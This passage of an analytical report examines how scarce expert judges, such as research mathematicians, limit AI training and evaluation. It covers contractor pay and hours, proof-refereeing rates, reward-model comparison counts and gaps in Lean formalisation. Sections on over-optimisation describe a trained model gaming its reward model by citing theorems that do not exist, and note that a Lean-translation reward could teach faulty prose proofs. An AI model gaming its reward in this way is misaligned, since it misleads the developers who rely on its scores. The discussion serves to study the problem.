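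Dividing the same $4 million a day among 30,000 people gives a more believable $133 each. At Mercor's advertised average rate of $111 an hour, the $4 million pays for about 36,000 hours of work a day, or around eight hours a week per person. This is equivalent to about 6,300 people working full time.

Mercor's competitors also claim large totals. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 "M.A.'s, Ph.D.'s, and college graduates", according to beSpacific, but that category is too broad to show how many could referee a proof. According to *The army of fact-checkers marking AI's homework* (Fortson, 2025), Surge AI has recruited more than a million people, and its founder looks for talent on MathOverflow, a forum for professional mathematicians. Dagens PS, citing the magazine Fast Company, puts Surge's workforce in the hundreds of thousands.

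Even a long list of real specialists can lack a qualified judge for a particular item. Suppose a company signed up 10,000 research mathematicians, a tenth of the profession by the earlier rough estimate, and they were spread randomly across the field's 6,000 narrow topics. About 19% of the topics would have nobody, and about 77% would have fewer than the three referees that First Proof recruited for each problem. Actual coverage would be better because people can often judge work in neighbouring topics, but no company is known to have anything like 10,000 research mathematicians.

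Vetting mostly establishes that applicants belong to the profession they claim. An AI system interviews them on video, and Mercor's staff review the result, according to Fortune (2026). A small percentage must also share their screens to show how they work. When Kozak described a case she had handled, the system asked follow-up questions like those she was used to hearing from supervisors. This is a sensible way to identify an experienced social worker, but it is less useful for judging whether a geometer would notice a false lemma, because that depends on the lemma. Giving applicants real outputs with planted flaws, as Leike recommends for testing oversight methods, would be more informative, but someone would have to plant suitable flaws in every speciality.

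### Four students and a thousand problems each

A small review of mathematical problems shows how closely a reviewer's expertise must match the problem. In *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to collect 14,056 research-level problems from papers and problem lists. They then paid four doctoral students in mathematics $26 a review to check a sample. Each student received about 1,000 problems from their own field and chose the ones that felt familiar enough to judge.

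The students returned 138 usable reviews. One, who worked on number theory and arithmetic geometry, wrote 99, and the others wrote 21, 13 and 5. These counts don't measure how many problems each student could have judged, because Son and colleagues asked for at least 25 reviews and three students joined late. But they did not expect a doctoral student to be able to review every problem, even in a pool already matched to the student's field.

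The task was also much easier than checking a proof. The students rated whether a specialist could understand the statement and start work without the original paper. They did not have to solve the problem or check whether anyone else had. Some faults were still subtle. For example, one student replaced a strict condition on the curvature of a space with a weak one, because the choice affects whether the question already has an answer. Each problem had only one reviewer, so we don't know whether another specialist would have agreed.

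At $26 per review, reviewing all 14,056 problems in the collection would cost about $365,000, which a large developer could easily afford. Finding the reviewers would be harder, because the problems have 11,611 different topic labels. Son and colleagues generated 220,000 attempted solutions but did not filter them for correctness, because correct answers are mostly unavailable or hard to collect at that scale.

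### How supply responds to price

The expert hours available each week for a given item are roughly

$$H = N \times s \times h$$

where *N* is the number of people qualified to judge it, *s* the share of them who accept the work and *h* the hours each gives. Higher pay can raise *s* and *h* within weeks, but raising *N* takes years.

The quickest way to increase supply is to get more hours from people who already do the work. In January 2026 Fortune reported that Mercor advertised an average of $86 an hour and paid out about $2 million a day, which is roughly 23,000 hours a day. The later figures of $111 an hour and $4 million a day imply that hours rose by about 55% while average pay rose by 29%. If Mercor had about 30,000 active contractors throughout, the average contractor went from about five hours a week to about eight. This calculation is crude, because it uses rounded company figures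 and the mix of professions may have changed, but it suggests that supply across all professions responds strongly to demand and pay.

However, each expert has limited hours. Melania Poonacha, a hospital paediatrician in San Francisco, works 50 to 60 hours a week and about ten more for Mercor on her days off. A higher rate might persuade her to work a few more hours, or let her earn the same amount in less time.

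Pay can also attract people from other work, but many of Mercor's recruits had time to spare. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who lost his job in 2024, spends 20 to 30 hours a week criticising news articles written by AI. Sara Kubik, a lawyer with her own practice, takes projects in slow months. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also describes underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees struggling to find jobs. A mathematician with a full schedule has to give up something such as research, teaching or refereeing for journals to do this work.

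A large enough offer would still persuade many specialists. At $250 an hour, the top of Mercor's range for doctors, 2,000 hours of work a year would pay $500,000, well above most academic salaries. In September 2026, OpenAI spent a week running an unreleased model on the Navier–Stokes problem and other open questions. Mint estimates that the computing cost $22.5 million, based on the prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The same amount would pay 45 specialists $500,000 each for a year. A developer that needs ten particular people can probably afford them if they are willing to do the work.

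Training new experts is the slowest way to enlarge the pool. A doctorate usually takes five or six years, so someone who began one in autumn 2026 because of today's pay rates would finish after 2030. American universities award about 2,000 doctorates in mathematics and statistics a year. Raising that number by a tenth would add 200 people a year to a profession of perhaps 100,000. The intermediaries' own predictions don't encourage anyone to start a doctorate. Foody told Fortune (2025) that AI will automate "maybe two-thirds of knowledge work".

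Models may also surpass a new expert's skills before that expert finishes training. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years. According to Dagens PS, he then gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT and gets an answer in half an hour.

Foody says that developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, a claim that helps him recruit experts and impress investors. If he is right, and if the hours experts work keep responding to pay as they seem to have done in 2026, closing the gap would take an average rate of roughly $210 to $250 an hour. That estimate is for the whole market, and higher pay can't buy more than 17 people's time on a topic with only 17 specialists.

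### Conflicts of interest and refusals

Paying specialists can make them unsuitable for other kinds of judging. Contractors work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives, so a specialist who finds a serious flaw in a model's proof may not be free to publish it. Journal editors and organizers of independent tests also want referees with no stake in the result.

Suppose that ten of the 17 specialists in a topic work for AI developers and three others helped to write the proof under review. Only four remain for an independent review, and they may not have time. By hiring specialists, a developer can therefore ease its own shortage while worsening everyone else's. This effect is inferred from the small numbers rather than measured, and it matters little in large professions such as medicine.

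The people who know a problem best may already be involved with one developer or in dispute with another. In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced three proofs that made progress towards the Navier–Stokes problem. He had worked on them with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Mint reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of pressing him not to credit Alpöge. OpenAI published its claimed solution to the full problem shortly afterwards. Buckmaster and Alpöge were probably among the people best prepared to read it, but neither was a neutral referee.

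Intermediaries can also have conflicts of interest. Vinn and Hu (2025) reported for Reuters that Scale AI was losing customers after it took investment from Meta, which competes with many of them.

Other experts object to the work itself. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) urges mathematicians to consider the ethical consequences of their work and "if necessary withdraw from harmful work". It asks them to accept only partnerships that respect its values, and lists warfare and mass surveillance among its concerns. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration acknowledges that lucrative industry offers have attracted some mathematicians while universities are short of money. Signing it does not mean refusing to grade proofs, and some signatories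 may well do paid work for developers. But an extra $50 an hour is unlikely to persuade experts who refuse on principle.

Contract terms also deter some people. Laura Kittel, an academic whom Mint interviewed, read Mercor's contract as giving away rights to her existing and future papers. When she tried to amend it, an AI assistant replied that she couldn't. Mercor says the contract covers only material that a worker chooses to use on a project.

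### Experts who ask a chatbot

Even qualified contractors may not supply their own judgement. Mercor makes its workers install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to write their critiques of AI output. A company spokeswoman acknowledged to the Wall Street Journal that some had been caught doing so. She did not say how common this is, but the incentive is obvious, since a chatbot can write a plausible critique in seconds.

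Suppose an expert errs on 10% of hard items and a chatbot on 40%, and that contractors copy the chatbot's verdict 30% of the time. The average error rate rises to 19%. If the errors were random, a developer would need about 1.7 times as many labels, by the earlier formula. The actual number may be higher, because people who copy the same chatbot share its mistakes. If the chatbot resembles the model in training, it may also approve the errors that the developer hired people to find.

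Stricter policing may also deter specialists who can easily earn money elsewhere, because they risk losing pay if they are accused of cheating. Dagens PS describes a worker whose account was closed after such accusations, which the worker denies, with $3,000 of work unpaid.

### Where money works

The case for paying more is strong in large professions. Mercor is only a few years old and has already found doctors, lawyers, bankers and social workers to work on AI training. Hundreds of people may be working on Kozak's project alone. Almost any competent paediatrician can judge advice about a child's fever, and the United States has roughly a million doctors of all kinds. Everyday professional tasks make up much of what customers pay for AI systems to do, and few of these tasks need one of the top ten people in a field.

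Developers may not need a judge for every hard problem either. Son and colleagues trained models on the models' own unchecked solutions, after removing fabricated citations and outputs that made no real attempt. Two AI judges rated only about 4% of a sample of these solutions as correct, but the training still raised scores on graduate- and research-level tests by about two points. Some improvement is therefore possible without experts, though the researchers still needed tests with known answers to measure it.

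Foody plans to grow Mercor's workforce "by many orders of magnitude". Three orders of magnitude would mean 30 million people, which is conceivable only if nearly any professional can do the work. Recruiting on that scale would not help much with judging a report of a flaw in curl, because that takes someone who already knows the program.

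## How many judgements can experts supply, and how fast?

Even a developer who has hired every available expert gets a limited number of judgements from them each week. The usefulness of that supply depends on both throughput, the number of finished judgements a group delivers per week, and latency, the time from a model producing an output to a usable judgement of it. A group can have high throughput and still be slow. For example, a hundred referees who each take six months will deliver many judgements, but the developer will wait six months for each one.

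### From people to judgements

Multiplying the number of qualified people (*N*) by the share who accept the work (*s*) and the weekly hours each gives (*h*) produced the earlier estimate of expert hours. Dividing those hours by the time each item takes gives the throughput:

$$\text{items judged per week} = \frac{N \times s \times h}{t \times k}$$

Here *t* is the number of hours one judge spends on an item, and *k* is the number of judges who assess it.

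The number of qualified experts, *N*, varies most between fields. Curl's security team has seven members and a narrow topic in mathematics has perhaps 17 specialists, while the United States has about a million doctors. The time per judgement ranges from the three minutes that Wen and colleagues gave their readers to several hours for a short research proof. Weekly hours per expert are mostly between five and forty. The share of experts who accept the work is hard to estimate, because those who decline rarely leave a record. The developer chooses *k*, the number of judgements per item, and raising it from one to three cuts throughput by two thirds.

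### Sixty expert-days for 39 proofs

First Proof's second batch shows how long research mathematics takes to judge. Thirty referees met for two days and graded 39 solutions. That took 60 expert-days (an expert-day is one working day of one qualified judge), or 0.65 solutions per expert-day. Each solution had two or three referees, so the referees wrote between 78 and 117 reports, each taking roughly four to six hours.

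This rate may be an overestimate. Abouzaid and colleagues report that grading ran from 4 to 8 June, although the meeting covered only the first two days. If the referees worked on all five days, they graded 0.26 solutions per expert-day.

The table applies both rates to two larger jobs. The first is refereeing the 719 manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three of its 722. The second is making 100,000 preference comparisons, each between two proofs.

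| Job | At 0.65 proofs per expert-day | At 0.26 proofs per expert-day |
|---|---|---|
| 719 manuscripts | 1,100 expert-days | 2,800 expert-days |
| 100,000 comparisons of two proofs | 1,400 expert-years | 3,500 expert-years |

These figures are calculated rather than measured. They assume that every proof resembles a First Proof solution, which could be at most 12 pages long, and that two or three specialists read each one. They also assume that comparing two proofs takes twice as long as grading one, and that an expert works 220 days a year. Longer manuscripts would take more time, but related manuscripts might take less because a reader could judge several together.

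A developer could make the comparisons with much less expert time. With one reader per proof instead of two or three, the 1,400 expert-years fall to between 470 and 700. Ranking also helps, as it did for InstructGPT. A judge who ranks nine proofs of the same statement produces 36 comparisons from nine readings, so 100,000 comparisons need only 25,000 readings. With both changes, the job takes about 60 to 90 expert-years, which a large developer could afford. But nobody would catch a reader's mistakes, and one misread proof would affect eight comparisons.

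### How many comparisons training has used

*Llama 2* (2023) gives unusually full figures for Meta's chat model. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two replies and chose the better one. Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons in 14 weekly batches, an average of about 101,000 a week. The 100,000 comparisons from the proof-reading job above would therefore have covered about one week of the project. More data was still making the reward models more accurate when Meta stopped collecting it.

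The replies averaged only 234 tokens, so annotators could judge them quickly, and almost any careful reader was qualified to judge replies on many of the topics. Developers have since become less open. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of their disclosures, found that the work after Llama 2 gave no information about how the developer used human preference data in training. Current demand for expert comparisons is therefore unknown.

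Public datasets give some idea of what specialists can supply. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 40,476 comparisons that the chip company Nvidia released for training reward models. It includes 4,918 comparisons in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, for which annotators needed a relevant degree, and 8,857 in programming, for which they needed experience as software engineers. Together, these two parts contain about as many comparisons as Meta collected in an average day.

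Nvidia had three to five people judge each item and explain their choice in a sentence or two. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions made an average of only 20 to 30 judgements each. Nvidia could divide the work among so many people because the prompts came from ordinary conversations with chatbots. A graduate in the subject could judge many of them, so the number of qualified people, *N*, was large even in the specialist parts.

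Agreement between the annotators was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This overstates their agreement, because the team had already dropped outlying votes and removed items on which people strongly disagreed. Reward models trained on the data still scored about ten percentage points above the previous best on two tests, so a developer can gain a good deal from tens of thousands of careful comparisons without collecting a million.

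### An hour for each comparison

Professional work takes longer to judge than a chatbot's reply, even when qualified people are plentiful. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal memo or building a financial spreadsheet. Experts from each occupation compared the models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which.

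Experts took more than an hour on average to make each comparison. Grading a task for the first time took them 109 minutes, still about a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional took on average to do the task.

The main comparison covered 220 tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour per comparison, grading would have taken about 250 expert-days per model and around 1,700 for all seven. That is more than refereeing OpenAI's manuscripts would take at First Proof's faster rate. OpenAI could organise this much grading because each occupation had many qualified people and no task depended on a handful of them.

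Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. In a follow-up, other experts re-examined cases in which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional, and preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings. Some of this disagreement reflects taste, since the experts also considered style and layout, but a developer who wants a reliable judgement still has to pay several experts to assess each item.

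Reviewing also limits how much time a fast model can save. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than a professional, but Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that the speedup would fall to 1.39 times if an expert reviewed every attempt, asked for another when it fell short, and did the task themselves if none was good enough. On the same figures, even a model whose work never needed redoing would make the process only about 3.6 times faster, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking each piece. A faster model would hardly shorten the process, though experts would probably get quicker at checking with practice.

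Expert comparisons take so long that researchers use them sparingly. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, used a language model to grade GDPval tasks and checked it against human experts on 32 comparisons. The model agreed with the experts on 23. With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%. A thousand comparisons would narrow the margin of error to about three percentage points either way, but would take at least 125 expert-days.

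### Why judgements go stale

Experts may deliver enough judgements but deliver them too late. A reward model learns from outputs that people have already judged, but the model it scores keeps changing during training. If the new outputs differ from the judged ones, the reward model has to score a kind of work it wasn't trained on.

Suppose that in the first batch of proofs, careful citations usually accompany sound arguments. A reward model may learn to give high scores to proofs with many citations. Training then makes the model that writes the proofs cite a theorem at every step, whether or not the theorem exists. Citations no longer indicate a sound argument, but the reward model keeps rewarding them until someone judges the new proofs.

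Researchers call the resulting damage over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it without human judges, because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. They used a large reward model in place of the human judge to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised language models against the smaller reward models, and used the large one to check whether the outputs had really improved.

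The small reward models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose at first and later fell. In one version of the experiment, the language model wrote many outputs and the small reward model picked the best. The true gain then followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* measures how far the chosen outputs have moved from what the original model would typically write. The number α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors undo the improvement. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and by α/β the whole gain has gone. A developer who watches only the reward model's score would see steady progress throughout.

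More comparisons raised the peak and reduced the later decline. Using four times as many comparisons to train a reward model gave a large improvement, but training it four times on the same comparisons gave none. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point, as Ouyang and colleagues did, worked much like stopping the training early. The penalty did not produce better outputs for the same amount of movement, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

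A reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on outputs unlike those it learned from, so Meta collected new comparisons of outputs from the latest version of Llama 2 before each new round of training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds and found that over-optimisation decreased with each one, though the improvement levelled off after three. If this holds for human judges, a developer may need only a few rounds. Three rounds would take about three weeks if each took a week, but 18 months if each took six months.

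A developer can also get more from old judgements. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes retraining the reward model with more weight on the judged outputs that the current model is most likely to write, which corrects for the change in the mix of outputs. But if a model begins to use a kind of argument that no judge has seen, there are no old judgements of it to reweight.

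### What a thousand times as many comparisons buys

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. At First Proof's faster rate, comparing 2,000 pairs of proofs would take about 28 expert-years. The 2,000-comparison threshold comes from everyday tasks and models of the GPT-3 generation, so it may not apply to a current model that has already learned a lot of mathematics.

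Beyond the threshold, each extra comparison adds less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain why with a simple model. Each comparison involves two outputs, so *M* comparisons provide information about at most 2*M* outputs. A developer who relies only on these comparisons can do no better than choose the best output among them. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 2*M* random outputs exceeds the average by no more than

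$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2M)}$$

This ceiling is 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ for a million. Making a thousand times as many comparisons thus raises it by less than 40%, and doubling the ceiling for 1,000 comparisons would take about eight trillion. The formula assumes that every judged output is relevant to the question. If the developer restricts how far the model may move from its starting point, the gain also cannot exceed σ√(2*K*), where *K* is the square of Gao and colleagues' distance *d*. A developer with few comparisons should therefore also train less hard against them.

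To test the prediction, the researchers trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model as the judge. The square root of the logarithm of *M* accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain, while a straight line accounted for at most 57%. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

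On this evidence, a developer with 10,000 expert comparisons instead of a million loses only about a sixth of the possible gain. A shortage of comparisons therefore does less harm than one might expect, but paying for more soon becomes a poor way to improve a model. Aouad and colleagues did not test human judges or new comparisons collected during training. The noise in their data was random, so the result does not cover mistakes that most experts share.

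### Months of waiting for days of reading

First Proof's referees graded quickly. The systems finished their runs by 1 June, and the referees finished grading by 8 June. But the referees had agreed beforehand to set aside time for the work.

A mathematics journal commonly takes six months or more to decide on a paper, and a year is not unusual. Even if the referee needs a full week to read the paper, most of that time is spent waiting for someone to agree to referee it or for that person to find a free week. Better organisation can remove much of this delay without adding experts, but it can't shorten the reading.

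Some work can take experts years to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. A dozen referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years but could not certify all of it, and the journal published it in 2005 anyway.

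Hales then led an effort to have a computer verify his Kepler proof. He estimated that this took about 20 work-years and produced some 500,000 lines of proof scripts, according to the Indian Express. More referees might have covered more of the proof, but each would still have relied on the others for the parts they had not read.

A rule from queueing theory, known as Little's law, connects waiting time with the number of unfinished items. In a queue that is not growing over the long run,

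$$\text{average backlog} = \text{arrival rate} \times \text{average waiting time}$$

If a developer sends 20 proofs a week to experts who return a verdict on each one six months after receiving it, about 520 proofs are always awaiting a verdict. If the developer also trains a new version of the model each week, every verdict concerns a version that is 26 weeks out of date. When proofs arrive faster than experts can judge them, the backlog and the time to a verdict both keep growing.

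Waits become long even before the experts reach full capacity. In the simplest textbook queue, where one judge handles items that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average wait in weeks is

$$\frac{1}{\text{weekly capacity} - \text{weekly arrivals}}$$

A judge who can handle ten items a week takes an average of one week to return each item if nine arrive per week, and ten weeks if 9.9 arrive. A developer who wants fast verdicts therefore has to pay some experts to be available when there is nothing to judge. This is easy to arrange with a large pool of doctors but expensive when a topic has only 17 specialists, all with other work.

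OpenAI's manuscripts arrived all at once, so the time needed to check them depends mostly on how many hours mathematicians give them. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that researchers say checking the results could take years. The earlier arithmetic supports this if volunteers do the work. A hundred suitable mathematicians each giving two hours a week would need about 10 months at First Proof's faster rate and just over two years at the slower one. Working full time, they would need between two and six weeks.

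### Where there are enough experts

The throughput formula shows which fields have spare capacity. The table assumes that 10% of qualified people take part and work eight hours a week each, roughly the average for Mercor's contractors. The medical row uses GDPval's time of about an hour per comparison, with three judges. The mathematical rows use First Proof's faster rate and count two proofs per comparison.

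| Judges | Qualified people | Expert hours per comparison | Comparisons per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors in the United States | 1,000,000 | 3 | 267,000 |
| All research mathematicians | 100,000 | 25 | 3,200 |
| Specialists in one narrow mathematical topic | 17 | 25 | About one every two weeks |

If a tenth of doctors took part, they could supply more than twice Llama 2's weekly average, even at an hour per judgement. Recruiting that many would be difficult, but 4% would be enough to match that average. A small share would also be enough in other large professions, and for programming questions that any experienced engineer can answer. In these fields a developer may dislike the cost, but *N* does not limit the supply of judgements.

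The figure for all mathematicians is far too optimistic, because it would hold only if each proof reached someone who could judge it. The last row is closer to what a developer faces when a model writes a series of proofs on one topic. Large codebases have the same problem, since only a few maintainers know each one. In much laboratory science, the main delay is the time an experiment takes, which the formula leaves out.

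Evaluation needs far fewer judgements than training, so experts can often supply enough even in research mathematics. About 400 judgements on a random sample of proofs would measure a model's success rate to within five percentage points. At First Proof's faster rate, 30 suitable referees would need about four weeks to provide them, provided the sample covered only topics they knew. The developer would have to repeat this for each new model.

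## Can formal proof, rubrics or AI graders replace the expert?

In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, were still too hard for AI to solve under time pressure. Training a model to write such long proofs would require people to read its attempts, and he said, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that OpenAI announced a gold-medal score weeks later.

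An unreleased OpenAI model had solved five of that year's six olympiad problems in two 4.5-hour sessions, without internet access or other tools. Three former medallists graded its proofs and gave it 35 points out of 42, the lowest score that earned a gold medal. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the methods behind the AI results or rule out human involvement, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. OpenAI did post the proofs online for anyone to check.

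OpenAI has said much less about how it graded proofs during training. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, two of the three researchers on the project, describe reinforcement learning only in general terms. They say letting the model think for hours instead of minutes brought surprising gains, and that Wei graded one set of internal test results himself. Hsu also lists "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" among the project's general-purpose advances. This suggests OpenAI had found a way to reward proofs without a person reading each one, but the company has not explained the method, its error rate or how many human judgments it needed.

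Olympiad proofs are also much easier to judge than research, because the problems have known solutions and many former contestants can follow them. The result shows that Tao's bottleneck did not stop progress at the Olympiad level. For harder work, the best-documented ways to save expert time are computer-checked proofs, scoring criteria that experts write once, and models that grade outputs.

### What a Lean check certifies

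To formalise a proof, a person, or now often a model, writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The proof must not contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing argument, or assume extra axioms. If it passes, the formal statement is true given the definitions and the standard axioms, barring a bug in the kernel. Nobody has to trust the writer, so a model can try thousands of proofs and keep one that passes.

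Formal proof offers a stronger guarantee than any referee can, but the guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from what a mathematician meant. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen et al., 2026) describes a repair to a theorem in FormalSLT, a Lean project on statistical learning. The theorem concerned random gains that average zero given everything known beforehand, like winnings in a fair game. But the early version also required each gain to be known beforehand. A gain that meets both conditions must be exactly zero, so the theorem covered only games in which nobody wins or loses anything. Its proof was still valid, so it passed Lean's check.

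Such faults can be in definitions far from the theorem itself. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 pairs of informal and formal statements from 18 Lean projects, 110 of them mismatched. Models received each formal statement with the definitions it depends on and judged whether it preserved the meaning of the informal one. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time, compared with the 56% it would have scored by calling every pair a mismatch. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, supplied the first set of reference labels, and a person decided only the cases it found uncertain. The 82.7% score therefore partly measures agreement between two models from the same company.

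The researchers looked for suspicious cases, so their collection does not show how common mismatches are. *Paper2Lean* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that formalises research papers, gives a better idea. Experts audited 494 formalised items and found that 21, or about 4%, were not faithful to the source. At that rate, a paper with 20 formalised items would contain nearly one mismatch on average.

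Checking statements takes far less expert time than checking proofs. Qiu and colleagues cite a Lean project on Brownian motion whose main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results. A pruning tool selected 14 of them for a person to review. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that links each assumption in a Lean theorem to the matching phrase in the paper, so the paper's author can confirm the translation without reading any Lean proofs. Its creators tried it on three of their own papers. In one, about neural causal models, the tool proved 20 of the 29 results. It also refuted two that nobody could repair without giving up the claim, though neither was a main result.

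A model can also look for mistranslations by checking whether the formal statement is easy to prove or disprove. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), an AI auditor was told that a simple proof or disproof of a formalised theorem would be a "wonderful outcome", because it would point to a faulty translation. Theorems in the *Annals*, a leading journal, seldom have simple proofs. This test would probably have caught the fair game in which nobody wins, but it can't catch a mistranslation that is as hard to prove as the original.

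Even simple statements still need someone who knows Lean to check their formalisation. Epoch AI built a test from 68 of the problems Paul Erdős left behind. Google's collection of formalised conjectures already covered 50, and Epoch AI had a model formalise the other 18. Epoch AI says its staff are not Lean experts and may have missed errors, so it was seeking further expert review.

Many results have no Lean proof. OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for fewer than half of the families of results it released in October 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines 38 of these families and labels the main result as formalised in 19, although the researchers could confirm only part of the formalisation in two of those. Another five have Lean code only for companion results or supporting lemmas, so a label such as "includes Lean" can mean different things. Qiu and colleagues also found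 a manuscript in the release that requires a two-dimensional object, a requirement missing from the Lean version. OpenAI acknowledges this difference in its documentation.

### Two different proofs of the Navier–Stokes result

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof can differ from the prose proof. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). It published the proof in prose and in Lean, a formal proof language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared parts of the two versions in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they prove different things in different ways.

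In their simplest example, they gave ChatGPT a false proof that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. They told ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, but it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. The theorem was true, so the Lean check passed even though the prose proof was wrong.

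In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the derivatives of a solution using derivatives of the input. The prose version needs four more derivatives of the input than it controls in the output. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs five more. The prose argument uses the sum of 1/(1 + |*k*|)³ over the points *k* of a two-dimensional grid, while the Lean proof uses a similar sum with a fourth power. Both sums are finite, so the mismatch doesn't suggest that the prose lemma is false. Elsewhere, an estimate involving the fluid's pressure has a different bound and a substantially different proof in Lean.

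Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's prose is wrong. Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Readers can therefore trust the theorem, but anyone who wants to learn from the prose or reuse one of its lemmas still needs a specialist to check it. AI can also help with the comparison. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which lemma worried them, it located the missing derivative in both versions in under four minutes.

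The mismatch also affects training. If a developer rewarded a prose proof whenever a model could translate it into Lean code that passes, Proof B, the faulty argument about uniform convergence, would earn the reward, because a competent translator would choose *N* in the right order and produce a valid proof. This would train the model to write faulty prose proofs of true theorems. Rewarding Lean proofs directly avoids the problem, but it trains the model to write Lean instead of prose.

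Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than predicting whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. The result concerns all possible texts, so it rules out a perfect automatic translator but gives little indication of how hard it is to translate one well-written paper, especially if the translator can ask the author what a sentence means.

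### Who had the idea first?

A proof can also be correct without being new. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten results that an internal version of its Astra model had found on long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding the solutions cost about $2,000 and that the model then formalised each one in Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness.

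Within days, experts complained about how OpenAI had credited earlier work. The new bound on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Miller accused the company of effectively plagiarising his work. Another result, the construction of a group that simpler groups cannot approximate in a certain way, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Yet OpenAI said in its first press release that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

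OpenAI later corrected that sentence and promised small updates to the paper. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the second result and blamed the company's publicity. Whether the omissions amount to misconduct depends on what OpenAI knew, which outsiders can't establish. It is easy to confirm that the earlier papers exist once someone points to them. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) recalls quickly seeing the problem after a friend showed him the announcement. Most readers would take far longer to notice it, if they noticed it at all.

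The correctness of the ten results has held up better. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments from their own review project and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result. The assessments vary in depth, and one reviewer wanted major revisions to a proof about volumes because its steps were too compressed to verify. An apparent error in another proof came from the review itself. Software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol, turning the probability of failure into the probability of success.

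Mathematicians also want to learn from a proof. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, write that the true value of a proof lies in the insights and tools it offers. Sienicki and Sienicki note that Fournier-Facio, despite his criticism, used the group construction to find a different source of examples. He could do so because he understood how the argument worked, which he could not have learned from a passing Lean check.

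### Writing the criteria once

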